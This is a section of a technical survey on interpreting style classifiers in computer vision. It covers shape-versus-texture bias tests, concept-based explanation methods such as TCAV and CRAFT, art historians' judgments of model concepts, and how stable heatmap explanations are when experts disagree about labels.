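When shape and texture conflicted, people mostly classified the image by its shape, while the networks mostly classified it by its texture. Many researchers concluded that convolutional networks trained on photographs rely more on texture than on shape, which seemed to fit the networks' success with artistic style.

Two recent studies dispute this. Burgert and colleagues point out that the texture covers the background as well as the object, so a network that adds up evidence over the whole image receives more evidence for the texture class. The texture also includes colours and pieces of outline. The human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have encouraged them to choose the shape. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) supports the point about the background. Removing the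 texture from around the object raised the models' shape-bias scores, although the shape had not changed.

Burgert and colleagues suppressed one cue at a time instead of putting cues in conflict. They tested people and networks on photographs of 16 kinds of object and recorded what share of the original accuracy remained.

| Alteration | ResNet-50, standard training | ResNet-50, modern training | People |
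|---|---|---|---|
| Texture smoothed with a bilateral filter | 80% | 87% | 98% |
| Patches shuffled, 3-by-3 grid | 83% | 94% | 97% |
| Patches shuffled, 6-by-6 grid | 28% | 62% | 76% |
| Greyscale | 92% | 95% | 100% |

They concluded that the standard network depends mainly on local shape, meaning the contours of an object's parts, which the finer shuffle breaks up. But the alterations were not equally strong. By their measures, a nearly identical filter left about half the texture, while the finer shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape. The two scales are not strictly comparable, but the test may well understate how much the network uses texture.

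Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, object to measuring shape bias as a ratio, because a model that identifies 8% of shapes and 2% of textures scores 0.8, the same as one that identifies 80% and 20%. (This Kim did not write the manga-artist study.) They also found that people often disagreed about which texture the original test's images contained. Their test presents shape and texture in separate images, chosen from classes that either shape or texture clearly identifies. It records how high the correct label ranks among all the labels the network can give. A standard ResNet-50 had a texture preference of 0.77 on the original test and 0.49, almost exactly balanced, on the new one.

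This test measures how well a network recognises each cue alone, not which cue it follows when they conflict. Kim and colleagues judged the test partly by whether it gave the results they expected for networks trained in different ways, which is a fairly weak check.

Together, the new studies make it hard to argue that convolutional networks have a fixed preference for texture, but they do not show that a style classifier ignores texture. Burgert and colleagues found that how much a network relies on each cue varies with the task, even when its design stays the same. Networks trained on medical images depended more on colour, and those trained on aerial and satellite images depended more on texture. Finding out what a style classifier uses therefore requires testing it on the kind of pictures it classifies.

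### When the altered picture is merely strange

The main objection to all these tests is that altered pictures are unlike anything in the training data. Shuffling a painting's patches creates seams that no real painting has, and the network may fail because of them. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that their alterations can introduce such artefacts.

Matched controls are the most direct way to check whether the network's output changed because the cue was removed or because the edit made the picture unlike the training images. But matching the average pixel change does not guarantee that two edited pictures are equally unlike those images. A faint tint and a row of hard-edged grey boxes can change the pixels by the same average amount, though the boxes also add edges to which many filters respond. A better control for a mask over the signature is a mask of the same size and colour elsewhere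 in the picture, over an area with similar brushwork.

Using two different alterations for the same cue also helps. Burgert and colleagues used two ways of removing texture (a bilateral filter and Gaussian blur) and two ways of removing shape (shuffling patches and rotating them in place). If both alterations lower the score, the drop is less likely to be an artefact of one of them. Milder alterations can reduce the problem too. Mishra, Shah and colleagues (2020) argue in *Learning Visual Representations for Transfer Learning by Suppressing Texture* that smoothing away a picture's texture keeps it closer to ordinary photographs than replacing the texture with that of a painting.

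The design of the classifier can make some masks unnecessary. In *I was painted by*, Kipke, Brinkmeyer and colleagues (2025) built a convolutional network that attributes Greek vase paintings from a set of image segments instead of one picture. Researchers can choose which segments to include, so they could leave out the faces, for instance, without covering them with grey boxes.

A small drop also needs checking, because a network may withstand changes to an important cue if its training included similar alterations. De Rooij suggests that random colour changes during the transformer's original training may explain why it was less affected by rotated hues than by overlays.

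Training a new network on the altered pictures, as in the manga study, answers the objection more completely because the pictures are then familiar to the network. However, the new network may learn to use a different cue. Suppose an illustrator's pages always have both distinctive hatching and distinctive lettering, and the original network uses only the hatching. A new network trained on pages without hatching can learn the lettering and do just as well, even though the original network would fail on those pages. Adding altered pictures to the original training set can also change which cues a network uses. Mishra and colleagues added smoothed photographs to make networks depend less on texture.

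It is therefore best to run both tests. If the original network's accuracy falls well below the control and a retrained network recovers the lost accuracy, the original probably used the cue, but the pictures contain other evidence that can replace it. If accuracy stays low after retraining, the cue probably carried information that the network could not get from the rest of the picture.

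## Breaking a style prediction into concepts

Concept methods analyze the network's activations, so researchers don't have to edit a cue out of the image to test it. Editing requires someone to suspect the cue already and know how to remove it, which is possible for hatching but not for a quality like "painterly". A concept is a direction in the activations that people can label by looking at the images that activate it. It may combine dozens of channels that mean little individually. Researchers either collect examples of a property and look for its direction, or use an algorithm to split the activations into recurring parts and then try to name them.

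### Starting from examples

The best-known method that starts from examples is Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV). *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced it for networks that classify photographs. To test for hatching, a researcher collects hatched images, sometimes as few as 30, and random ones. A linear classifier then learns to separate the activations that the two sets produce at a chosen layer of the network. The concept vector $v$ is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points towards the activations of the hatched images. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) describes a simpler way to compute $v$, which is to subtract the mean activation of the random images from that of the hatched ones.

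The sensitivity of the class score $s_c$ to the concept in picture $x$ is

$$S(x) = \nabla s_c(x)\cdot v$$

where the gradient $\nabla s_c$ lists how fast the score rises with each activation in the layer. In words, multiply each of these rates by the matching entry of $v$ and add up the products. The TCAV score is the share of the class's pictures for which the sensitivity is positive:

$$\text{TCAV} = \frac{\text{pictures of class } c \text{ with } S(x)>0}{\text{all pictures of class } c}$$

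The choice of examples matters a great deal, as the two classifiers from earlier illustrate. One multiplies the average of a line channel by 2, and the other does the same with a brown-ink channel. The table uses the difference of means, scaled to length 1, and lists lines before brown ink.

| Hatched examples | Their mean | Mean of other images | Concept vector | Sensitivity, line classifier | Sensitivity, brown classifier |
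|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In mixed inks | (0.9, 0.5) | (0.1, 0.5) | (1, 0) | 2 | 0 |
| Mostly in brown | (0.9, 0.8) | (0.1, 0.2) | (0.8, 0.6) | 1.6 | 1.2 |

With the brown examples, both classifiers get a TCAV score of 100% for "hatching", although one of them does not use lines. The score counts only whether each sensitivity is positive, so it also does not reflect the difference between sensitivities of 1.6 and 1.2.

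Even a random set of images yields a vector. To guard against meaningless vectors, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues repeat the training, typically 500 times, with a new random set of comparison images each time. They accept a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5. This test removed a spurious result in which "dotted" seemed important for zebras. But it would not detect the influence of the brown ink, because the same hatched examples tilt the vector towards brown in every run. Choosing better comparison images, such as unhatched drawings in the same ink, would fix this.

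*From Concepts to Judgments* (2026) defines the rule of thirds, a concept of layout, by contrasting pictures that follow the rule with pictures that don't. The paper concerns scores for aesthetic quality rather than style, but a similar pair of image sets could define "closed form" or "four-panel page".

In a network that averages its last feature maps before a single layer of weights, the gradient at those maps is the same for every picture, so a given concept vector scores either 0% or 100%. Intermediate scores can occur only at earlier layers. Sensitivity describes how the prediction would change if the concept increased, not how much of the concept the picture contains, so a page with no hatching can still have a positive sensitivity to hatching.

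### A test with a known answer

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues checked TCAV on networks whose cues they could identify without it. They wrote captions on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and trained four networks, varying how often the caption was wrong. Then they tested each network on photographs without captions. The network had used the image if its accuracy stayed high and the caption if its accuracy collapsed.

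All four networks recognised cabs mainly from the picture. For cucumbers, some relied more on the caption and others on the picture. The TCAV scores matched these results closely. The researchers also showed heatmaps from two of the networks to 50 people and asked how important the picture and the caption were. They correctly judged which mattered more only 52% of the time, about the same as guessing.

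A caption resembles a signature on a painting, so the result is encouraging for anyone who suspects that a network is using signatures to classify style. It is less informative about hatching, because an illustrator's line is much harder to separate from the objects it depicts in a set of examples than a caption is from a cab.

### Splitting activations into parts

Factorisation does not require anyone to suggest a concept in advance. The idea is to describe each patch of a picture as a mixture of a few recurring patterns of activation. Suppose that a layer has three channels, which respond to fine lines, dark edges and leafy texture, and that an algorithm has found two patterns. People look at the patches with the most of each and name them "cross-hatching", $v_1=(1,\,0.5,\,0)$, and "forest", $v_2=(0,\,0.5,\,1)$. One patch has the activations (0.8, 0.55, 0.3), which is 0.8 cross-hatching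 and 0.3 forest:

$$0.8\,(1,\,0.5,\,0) + 0.3\,(0,\,0.5,\,1) = (0.8,\,0.55,\,0.3)$$

Suppose one illustrator's score weights the three channels by 1.5, 1 and 0. One unit of cross-hatching then adds 1.5 + 0.5 = 2.0 to the score, and one unit of forest adds 0.5.

| Concept | Amount in the patch | Class weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-hatching | 0.8 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Forest | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.15 |

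The contributions add up to 1.75, the same score as the one computed directly from the channels. The classifier does not use leafy texture, but the forest concept still contributes a little because forests also have dark edges.

Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, turned this idea into a method for convolutional networks. They first gather the pictures that the network assigned to a class, including wrongly assigned ones, because the aim is to explain the network rather than the labels. They cut random crops from these pictures, enlarge them to the network's input size, and average each feature map over its positions. This gives a table $A$ with a row for each crop and a column for each channel. Non-negative matrix factorisation then looks for two smaller tables whose product comes as close to $A$ as possible:

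$$\min_{U\ge 0,\;V\ge 0}\ \frac{1}{2}\left\lVert A-UV^{\mathsf T}\right\rVert^2$$

Each column of $V$ is a concept, and each row of $U$ lists how much of every concept one crop contains. Neither table may contain negative numbers, so the concepts can only add to each other, as cross-hatching and forest do above. If a concept is hard to understand, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops that contain the most of it and factorises their activations at an earlier layer, where the network may not yet have merged several patterns into one. CRAFT can also trace a concept back to the pixels and draw a separate heatmap for it.

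To measure importance, CRAFT multiplies the amount of each concept by a random number between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activations, and records how the score varies. The total Sobol index of a concept is the share of this variance that involves the concept, alone or in combination with others:

$$S_j = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\operatorname{Var}(s_c \mid \text{all multipliers except the } j\text{th})\right]}{\operatorname{Var}(s_c)}$$

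In the example, the score is a simple sum, so each concept's index is its squared contribution divided by the sum of all the squared contributions. Cross-hatching gets 0.99 and forest 0.01, although forest contributed almost 9% of the score. Reports that rank concepts should therefore state which measure the ranking is based on.

### Do the concepts help people?

Fel and colleagues tested whether the concepts helped people predict how a network would classify new photographs. The averages below come from the scores they report for three sessions of each task.

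| Task | No explanation | Best heatmap method | CRAFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huskies and wolves, biased network | 62% | 82% | 94% |
| Two kinds of leaf | 75% | 85% | 86% |
| Two similar species of fox | 60% | 60% | 52% |

Concepts helped most with the huskies, where the task was to expose a bias. For the leaves, whose differences are hard for untrained people to see, CRAFT was barely better than the best heatmaps. For the foxes, where participants had to understand the network's mistakes, they did better without CRAFT. Many style tasks, such as distinguishing Baroque from Rococo, seem closer to the leaves and foxes than to the huskies.

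### Concepts in two vision-language models

The most thorough study of concepts in style recognition, published by Limpijankit and colleagues in March 2026, examines vision-language models rather than convolutional networks. It uses two sets of WikiArt images, one covering five modern styles and the other covering five early modern styles (Baroque, Northern Renaissance, Realism, Rococo and Romanticism). Qwen3 correctly identified the style of 71% of the early modern artworks, and LLaVA-1.5 identified 39%.

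They cut each picture into a 4-by-4 grid, which turned the 2,500 pictures in each art set into 40,000 patches. They asked the model to name the style of each patch and recorded its internal activations as it began to write the name. These activations can be negative, so they used semi-non-negative factorisation, which requires only the amounts to be non-negative. With a row of $Z$ for each patch, it minimises

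$$\left\lVert Z-UV^{\mathsf T}\right\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_{i,j}U_{ij}, \qquad U\ge 0$$

with each concept vector limited to a length of 1. The second term penalises large amounts, which encourages the algorithm to describe each patch with few concepts. They settled on 128 concepts and counted a concept as active only when its amount was high, which left about three per patch.

Next, the researchers trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts which style the model will name from the amounts of the concepts alone. Its weights show which concepts are associated with each style. For the early modern works, the probe predicted Qwen3's answers with up to 95% accuracy at the final layer, and with 85% accuracy when it was given only which concepts were active, without their amounts.

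These figures are weaker evidence for the concepts than they seem, because a probe with just eight concepts reached 89% at one of the late layers. The activations there contain most of the model's answer, so almost any reasonable summary of them will predict it. For LLaVA-1.5, the probe did well even at early layers, probably because the model answered with the same one or two styles nearly every time.

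The researchers therefore also intervened by subtracting concepts from the activations of a patch. Subtracting concepts with higher probe weights for a style tended to lower that style's probability more (a rank correlation of −0.71). The researchers also used the probe to choose the four patches for the blurring test described earlier, which used only pictures that the model had classified correctly. They also blurred four patches chosen at random from all sixteen and, separately, four chosen at random from the twelve not chosen with the probe, repeating each random choice ten times.

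The probability of the correct style fell even less with patches from those twelve than with fully random ones, which is further evidence that the probe found patches that matter. In one Romantic seascape, the patches it found covered the ship, the blue water and the birds.

### What the art historians thought

Six art historians on the team judged the concepts in two studies. In the first, three of them looked at the 24 patches that most strongly activated each concept, suggested labels, and rated from 1 to 5 how well the patches represented a single art-historical idea.

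| Coherence score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of concepts | 14 | 21 | 33 | 43 | 17 |

Of the 128 concepts, 93 (73%) scored 3 or more, and Limpijankit and colleagues conclude that most are coherent. This conclusion depends on counting a score of 3, which the rating form described as "some shared elements", as coherent. Only 60 concepts (47%) scored 4 or 5. The historians agreed moderately on these ratings, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.52 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance).

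In the second study, the historians saw 50 artworks, 35 that the model had classified correctly and 15 that it had misclassified. They named the style of each work, then saw three concepts for it without knowing which concepts the model associated with the work and which were random.

| Majority judgment | Model's top concepts | Random concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Not reflected in the artwork | 17% | 70% |
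| Irrelevant to the style | 29–33% | 93–96% |

The lower figure for the top concepts is their relevance to the style that the model named: the historians judged 22 of 75 irrelevant. The higher figure is for the style they had named themselves. The contrast with random concepts is large, so the method clearly finds properties that historians can connect with the styles. (The paper's conclusion gives the relevant share as 73%, but 22 irrelevant concepts out of 75 leave 71%.)

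The historians did not always agree on the styles. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement within a group beyond chance, was 0.52. Cohen's kappa, a similar measure for pairs, averaged 0.55 between each historian and the WikiArt labels. Both values indicate moderate agreement, which limits how well any concept could match the historians' views as a group.

### Two kinds of disagreement

Limpijankit and colleagues examined concepts whose relevance was not obvious to the historians. They first describe how the model can use one concept in predicting several styles. Their example is a concept consisting mainly of black-and-white illustrations, particularly Gustave Doré's for Dante's *Divine Comedy*. It was among the top concepts when the model correctly classified Dante Gabriel Rossetti's colour painting *The Garland* as Romantic, and it appeared again when the model wrongly classified Bruegel's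 *The Triumph of Death* as Baroque.

The historians could make sense of the Doré concept for the Rossetti once they saw the painting's other concepts, because together the concepts suggested Romanticism. Limpijankit and colleagues infer that the model connects different aspects of the same concept to different styles. For example, the crowds of suffering figures in the prints might matter for the Bruegel, while something else in the prints might matter for the Rossetti.

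There is a less interesting explanation. The activations for a small patch differ from those for a whole painting, so the researchers could not simply read patch concepts from the whole picture. They also factorised the activations of whole pictures, into 32 broader motifs, and matched each motif with the patch concepts that were unusually common in pictures containing it:

$$\text{PMI} = \log\frac{P(\text{patch concept}\mid\text{motif})}{P(\text{patch concept})}$$

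If a patch concept is active in 10% of all pictures but 40% of those with a certain motif, the ratio is 4. A new painting receives the patch concepts that usually accompany its motif, whether or not it contains them. Limpijankit and colleagues acknowledge that this sometimes gave the historians concepts absent from the picture. This may be why the Rossetti received the Doré concept. Checking whether that concept was active in any of the painting's own patches, and removing it there, would help decide between the explanations.

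The second pattern is over-reliance on content, as in the link between forests and Romanticism mentioned earlier. The historians accepted that nature is important in much Romantic art, but they didn't connect the forest concept with Romanticism when they saw it alone. The researchers suggest that this pattern is linked to the known tendency of vision-language models to favour objects.

The data may also strengthen the association. The historians noted that Romanticism and Realism overlap in WikiArt, and the model linked some concepts to Romanticism although the pictures were labeled Realism. One could test how much forests alone influence the model by counting how often it classifies wooded landscapes from several other styles as Romanticism.

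### From vision-language models to convolutional networks

Several steps of this study would be easier with a convolutional network. Its activations are usually non-negative already, so ordinary factorisation works. If the network averages its last feature maps before a single layer of weights, a probe is unnecessary because a concept's class weight can be calculated exactly from the network's own weights, as in the example of cross-hatching and forest. Blurring patches and asking historians to rate concepts would work the same way.

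Cutting pictures into patches needs care because a network with a fixed input size receives each patch of a 4-by-4 grid at four times its scale in the whole picture. Fine hatching turns into broad stripes, and a concept learned from such patches may not be active in the whole picture. *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors* (2020) avoids this problem by factorising the feature maps of whole pictures, with each position as a separate row. This also produces a heatmap for each concept and removes the need to match patches with motifs.

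No one has tested whether art historians would find a convolutional network's concepts as coherent as Qwen3's, or whether the same two kinds of disagreement would appear. A classifier that began as an object-recognition network might well rely too heavily on content too, given the drapery and pediment channels that Gonthier and colleagues found, though it has never learned from text to associate forests with Romanticism.

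Published applications of TCAV or CRAFT to convolutional style classifiers seem rare. *The Shape of Art History in the Eyes of the Machine*, an early related study, split its networks' activations into main axes of variation and compared them with art historians' ratings of 1,000 paintings on Wölfflin's paired terms. In a variant of AlexNet, the first axis had a correlation of −0.50 with planar versus recessional space, and the second had a correlation of 0.36 with linear versus painterly. Squaring these correlations shows that the first axis shares only 25% of its variation with the ratings, and the second only 13%. The researchers also suggest that the first axis could reflect a contrast between figurative and abstract art.

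Kim, Elgammal and Mazzone (2022), in *Formal Analysis of Art*, instead built the concepts into the classifier. They gave a modified VGG-16 a hidden layer with 58 units, one for each term from a list that included "gestural", "flat" and "warm". These units were connected to the style scores by a table of how strongly each term goes with each style, which came either from a language model or from art historians' judgments of sample paintings. The network trained only on style labels, so if the table links Expressionism with gestural marks, every Expressionist painting in training pushes the "gestural" unit's output up.

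They compared the units with seven art historians' judgments of 120 paintings, measuring the chance that a painting with a quality ranks above one without it, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. With the historians' table, "flat" reached 0.92 but "monochromatic" only 0.58, and many terms scored 0.5 or lower. The researchers explain that few styles are typically monochromatic, so the term does little to distinguish them. They also warn that training may lead some units to represent features that have no name. A unit labelled "warm" may therefore measure something else.

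*AI Art Neural Constellation* (Khan, Kim and colleagues, 2024) used the same framework to compare human and AI-generated art, keeping only the 15 terms that had scored above 0.75. None of the seven colour terms was among them. The network may still have used colour, since a painting in almost any style can be "warm" and a network could use colour in ways that these words don't describe.

### Naming a concept

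People usually name a concept from its strongest examples. In the study by Limpijankit and colleagues, about three of the 128 concepts are active in each of the 40,000 patches, so each concept would be active in roughly 900 patches on average. The historians saw 24 patches for each concept, under 3% of that average. The other patches may look different, so weaker examples are worth checking, as they are for single channels.

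People and language models can also find patterns where there are none. Limpijankit and colleagues had GPT-5.2 write labels, and another language model rated the best labelling method above its rivals in 92% of comparisons. But for one concept, the historians found "no discernible correlation" apart from human figures, while the generated label gave a confident, detailed description of dim interiors, strong backlighting and tense moments.

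One way to test a concept without naming it is to ask people to find an intruder among its image crops. Fel and colleagues showed people five crops, one of which came from a different concept in the same class. Machine-learning experts picked it out 70% of the time and other people 61%, compared with 20% for guessing. The images were photographs of objects, though, and for a concept such as "loose brushwork", laymen might find the intruder less often than painters would.

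### Concepts that mix form and content

Most of the concepts in the study by Limpijankit and colleagues combined form, content and style to some degree. One consisted entirely of Rococo patches, most of which also showed details of women. Mixed concepts may reflect how a model represents art, but they can also come from the factorisation.

The patch that was 0.8 cross-hatching and 0.3 forest shows how. Add the two concept vectors to get a new one, "hatched forest", $v_3=(1,\,1,\,1)$. The same patch is now 0.5 cross-hatching and 0.3 hatched forest:

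$$0.5\,(1,\,0.5,\,0)+0.3\,(1,\,1,\,1)=(0.8,\,0.55,\,0.3)$$

The activations and the score haven't changed, but the new concept has a class weight of 2.5 and contributes 0.75, while forest contributed 0.15. Its Sobol index is 0.36, compared with 0.01 for forest. Someone who sees trees in its top examples and names it "forest" would conclude that the classifier depends heavily on content.

Both descriptions are valid as long as every patch contains at least as much cross-hatching as forest. An unhatched forest would need a negative amount of cross-hatching in the second description, which the method doesn't allow. If an illustrator hatches every tree, their pictures contain no unhatched forest, and CRAFT normally takes its crops from pictures that the network assigned to a single class. Adding forests by artists who don't hatch would rule out the second description.

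Fel and colleagues acknowledge that their factorisation may not have a unique solution. They found little variation between runs, which suggests the results are repeatable, but an algorithm can produce the same mixed concept every time.

### What factorisation leaves out

Factorisation minimises the error in reproducing the activations rather than the score, so it can discard a feature that has a small activation but a large effect on the score. Suppose the patch also contains part of a signature, which activates a fourth channel at 0.2, and this channel has a class weight of 5. The signature adds 1.0 to the score, raising it to 2.75. Leaving it out adds only 0.02 to the error that CRAFT minimises, whereas leaving out the forest would add more than twice as much. An algorithm limited to two concepts would therefore tend to keep the forest and drop the signature.

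If we rebuilt the activations from the concepts and ran the rest of the network on them, the score would be 1.75 instead of 2.75, which would reveal the gap. Limpijankit and colleagues report that 128 concepts left about 5% of Qwen3's activations unexplained at the layer they used, measured by squared error. We can't tell from that figure alone how much of the decision depended on the unexplained 5%.

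The concepts may also miss layout. *Deep Feature Factorization For Concept Discovery* (2018) points out that shuffling the positions in a feature map does not affect the factorisation, just as with a Gram matrix. Random crops also cut up the layout before the network processes it. A concept found this way is therefore unlikely to represent the order of wide and narrow panels down a page.

Crops from a single class also can't show what the class lacks. If a network recognises Hergé partly by the absence of hatching, the pages it assigns to him will yield no hatching concept. Factorising his pages together with those of an illustrator who hatches heavily would yield one, with a negative class weight for Hergé.

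## Checking an explanation when experts disagree about style

Someone has to notice if a factorisation keeps the forest and drops the signature. Explanations of how a network recognises objects are usually checked against a traced outline, which isn't available for style. In a Romantic seascape, a historian might point to the storm, the loose paint and the shift from dark to light across the whole picture, but only the storm has anything like an edge to trace.

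Outlines are imperfect even for objects. Lobet and Chiaromonte (2026), in *Aligned explanations in neural networks*, note that a heatmap could mark one half of a cat when the model had used the other half. People also rely on some parts of what is inside an outline more than others. Muzellec, Alghetaa and colleagues (2025), in *MAPS*, showed people photographs for a tenth of a second and asked which of two objects they had seen. When the researchers removed everything except the object, people were still right 93% of the time, but the pictures they found hard only loosely matched those they found hard in the full photographs (a correlation of 0.38). With masks that kept the regions people had found most useful in earlier trials, accuracy fell to 83% but the correlation rose to 0.56.

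### Three checks

Without an outline, researchers can still ask experts whether an explanation is plausible, and they can test whether it is faithful by altering the cue it describes and measuring the effect on the output. They can also test whether the explanation is stable, meaning that it stays the same when they retrain the network from different random weights or train a different design on the same pictures. *Explain To Me* (2023) includes retraining among its measures for heatmaps, and also measures whether rotating or shifting the picture moves the heat with it.

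The results can differ, as in this invented example. Illustrator A hatches heavily, and A's books happen to be on yellowish paper. Two networks with the same design but different random starting weights learn to tell A's pages from B's. The table gives the average of $s_A - s_B$ on A's pages. Matched control edits barely change this average.

| Version of A's pages | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
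| Original | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Hatching replaced by flat grey | 2.9 | 0.6 |
| Paper made white | 0.4 | 2.8 |

One explanation of network 1 is that it recognises A's hatching. Experts on comics agree that hatching is typical of A, but removing it lowers the difference by only 0.1, so the explanation is plausible but unfaithful. Another explanation is that network 1 recognises the yellow paper. The experts find this absurd, but whitening the paper removes most of the difference, so the explanation is faithful to network 1. It is also unstable, because network 2 uses the hatching.

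That instability reflects a real difference between the two networks, so it doesn't make the explanation wrong. But network 1's dependence on the paper doesn't mean that any classifier trained on these pages will depend on it. An explanation of one classifier has to pass the effect check, while a general claim about what distinguishes the two illustrators' pages also has to be stable. Expert agreement matters when someone wants to use the explanation as art history.

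Heatmaps could hide this instability. Both cues cover A's pages, so the two networks' maps might look alike and pass the stability check.

### Similar predictions, different maps

*Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (Re Depaolini and Hasson, 2026) studies convolutional networks that predict how authentic an image looks. Like style, authenticity is a judgment about a whole picture, and nobody can outline it in the image. The data were AI-generated images that 25 people had rated separately for quality and for authenticity, meaning whether the image seemed natural or AI-generated.

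The researchers took six networks already trained on photographs and kept their weights fixed. For each network, they trained a small add-on ten times to predict the average authenticity rating, using different random starting weights and different splits of the images. They then made Grad-CAM maps of the predictions and compared the ten maps for each image.

| Network | Correlation with authenticity ratings | Same, with quality removed | Correlation between the ten maps | Overlap of their hottest 5% |
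|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow Twins | 0.62 | 0.24 | 0.99 | 0.77 |
| DenseNet161 | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.78 | 0.41 |
| EfficientNetB3 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.46 |
| ResNet152 | 0.51 | 0.15 | 0.99 | 0.77 |
| VGG16 | 0.54 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.81 |
| VGG19 | 0.56 | 0.03 | 0.99 | 0.77 |

The overlap is intersection over union, and two unrelated maps would score about 0.03. The maps were therefore mostly stable within one design but agreed much less between designs, even where the predictions were about equally good. The researchers also used two methods that mask parts of the image and record how the prediction changes. When they masked small squares, the correlation between the maps of different networks was close to zero on average, except between the two VGG networks (0.35). LIME, which masks irregular segments, also gave low correlations.

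The second column of figures explains part of the divergence. People's ratings of authenticity ($A$) and quality ($Q$) had a correlation of 0.84, so a network could predict authenticity quite well by measuring quality. To find out whether it did, the researchers calculated how far its predictions ($\hat A$) still followed the authenticity ratings once quality was taken out of both:

$$r(A,\hat A\mid Q)=\frac{r_{A\hat A}-r_{AQ}\,r_{Q\hat A}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{AQ}^2)(1-r_{Q\hat A}^2)}}$$

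For VGG16, the numerator is about 0.54 − 0.84 × 0.61 = 0.03, which is close to zero. For Barlow Twins, it is 0.62 − 0.84 × 0.60 = 0.12. VGG16's maps were as stable as any in the study, even though the network mainly tracked image quality.

The same calculation would also work for style. If historians rated how Romantic each painting was, and someone measured how much forest it contained, the formula would show whether a classifier's Romanticism score followed the ratings after accounting for the amount of forest.

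Re Depaolini and Hasson conclude that heatmaps from successful models are weak evidence for how people make such judgments. If several networks predict the ratings but highlight different things, their predictions give no reason to think that one map, rather than another, shows what people use. They add that asking people to mark the authentic regions wouldn't resolve this, because the task assumes that the cues are in particular parts of the image.

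The study is only an analogy for artistic style, because the researchers excluded prompt categories such as illustrations and art, and their networks predicted a rating rather than a class. Retraining only the add-on probably makes the maps look more stable than full retraining would. Full retraining can change what a channel responds to, as Gonthier and colleagues found with paintings.

Correlation is also a poor measure of agreement when evidence is evenly spread. Suppose one network's map has the values 1.02, 0.98, 1.02, 0.98 and another's has 0.98, 1.02, 0.98, 1.02. Both maps show almost the same evidence everywhere, yet their correlation is −1 because it depends only on the small deviations from each map's mean. Comparisons of style heatmaps should therefore report how uneven each map is before calculating how well they agree.

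Differences between maps can come from the explanation method as well as the network. Muzellec and colleagues compared 12 methods on networks that recognise objects, and the maps varied far more between methods than between retrained copies of one network. Chockler, Kelly and Kroening (2023) point out in *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers* that a single network can also have several correct explanations for one image. If either half of a hatched page is enough for the network to identify the illustrator, a map highlighting the left half and one highlighting the right may both be faithful. To find where a disagreement comes from, it helps to compare several methods on one network, then several networks using one method.

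### Labels that experts dispute

Checking an explanation against experts is even harder when they disagree about the label itself. *Have Large Vision-Language Models Mastered Art History?* (Strafforello, Soydaner and colleagues, 2024) tested four vision-language models on two public collections and on 147 works chosen by art historians, many of them hard to place in a single style. GPT-4o was the most accurate, at 52% on WikiArt and 65% on the historians' selection. These models are now old, so the accuracies are mostly of historical interest, but the errors are more useful because they show what the labels depend on.

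Some answers counted as wrong were merely less specific than the label. GPT-4o called several of Picasso's paintings Cubist when the label was Synthetic or Analytical Cubism. Whether other answers were wrong depended on facts outside the picture. GPT-4o classified Frank Stella's *Marrakech*, a painting of geometric patterns in contrasting colours, as Op Art. Strafforello and colleagues call this a striking mistake because Stella did not intend the visual vibration typical of Op Art, though they also point to deliberate irregularities visible up close. When CLIP labelled David's *The Death of Marat* as Minimalism, they gave Realism as the correct answer, although most textbooks would call the painting Neoclassical.

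Historians also base some style labels partly on when a picture was made. On a collection of oil paintings from 11 periods, LLaVA was right 39% of the time from the image alone, 55% when the question included the year, and 59% when it also included the painter. The extra information did not help on WikiArt. A convolutional classifier receives no date, so it has to find a visual substitute, and a faithful explanation will describe that substitute instead of the historians' reason.

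Strafforello and colleagues argue that scoring against a single label is too restrictive, since art historians often disagree about a painting's style and one work can belong to several styles. The six historians who worked with Limpijankit and colleagues also agreed only moderately. *From Data to Context* (2026), a talk given in Vienna, goes further, arguing that art history can no longer treat style as a definite category tied to a period. The project behind the talk used a language model to give artists style labels with probabilities, which specialists can then review. The project worked from exhibition records, not images, but an image dataset could store its labels in the same form.

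Disagreement about style affects the three checks unequally. If four historians call a painting Romantic and two call it Realist, their verdicts on an explanation of "Romantic" will partly reflect that split. It helps to ask them whether the explanation would be a good reason for the network's label, even if they would have chosen another, and to report results separately for works they agree on. The effect check doesn't need a correct label, because anyone can remove the forest and measure the change in the Romanticism score. Retraining doesn't need one either, but disputed labels in the training data can change what the network learns.

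### Visual kinship or a shortcut

Sometimes a model groups pictures differently from art historians, which does not by itself show that it has found something they missed. In *Artistic Style and the Play of Neural Style Representations*, a poster for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICLR, Dangeti, Gajula and colleagues report that models' groupings often depart from historical narratives in favour of "their own perceptual truths". The phrase suggests that the groups reflect a real likeness. The same four researchers had argued in *Style-based Clustering of Visual Artworks and the Play of Neural Style-Representations* (2024) that WikiArt's labels overlap heavily and fit human perception of style poorly, though they base this on what they call a quick inspection.

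There is some evidence that CLIP's mistakes reflect real likeness between paintings. It attributed nine of Picasso's paintings to Georges Braque, who painted similar Cubist works, and it tended to confuse styles that were close in time and appearance. A concept that looks irrelevant may also have a visual basis. The historians working with Limpijankit and colleagues suggested that a vision-language model might be using one such concept for its contrast of light and dark rather than for what it depicts.

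But a shortcut can also produce a convincing group. Strafforello and colleagues suggested that CLIP may have labelled Realist paintings as Romantic because of similar subject matter and biased training data. CLIP also applied "Contemporary Realism" to Baroque and Impressionist paintings, perhaps because it treated the words as ordinary adjectives. A convolutional network without text could not make that mistake, but it could still group pictures by subject or scanner.

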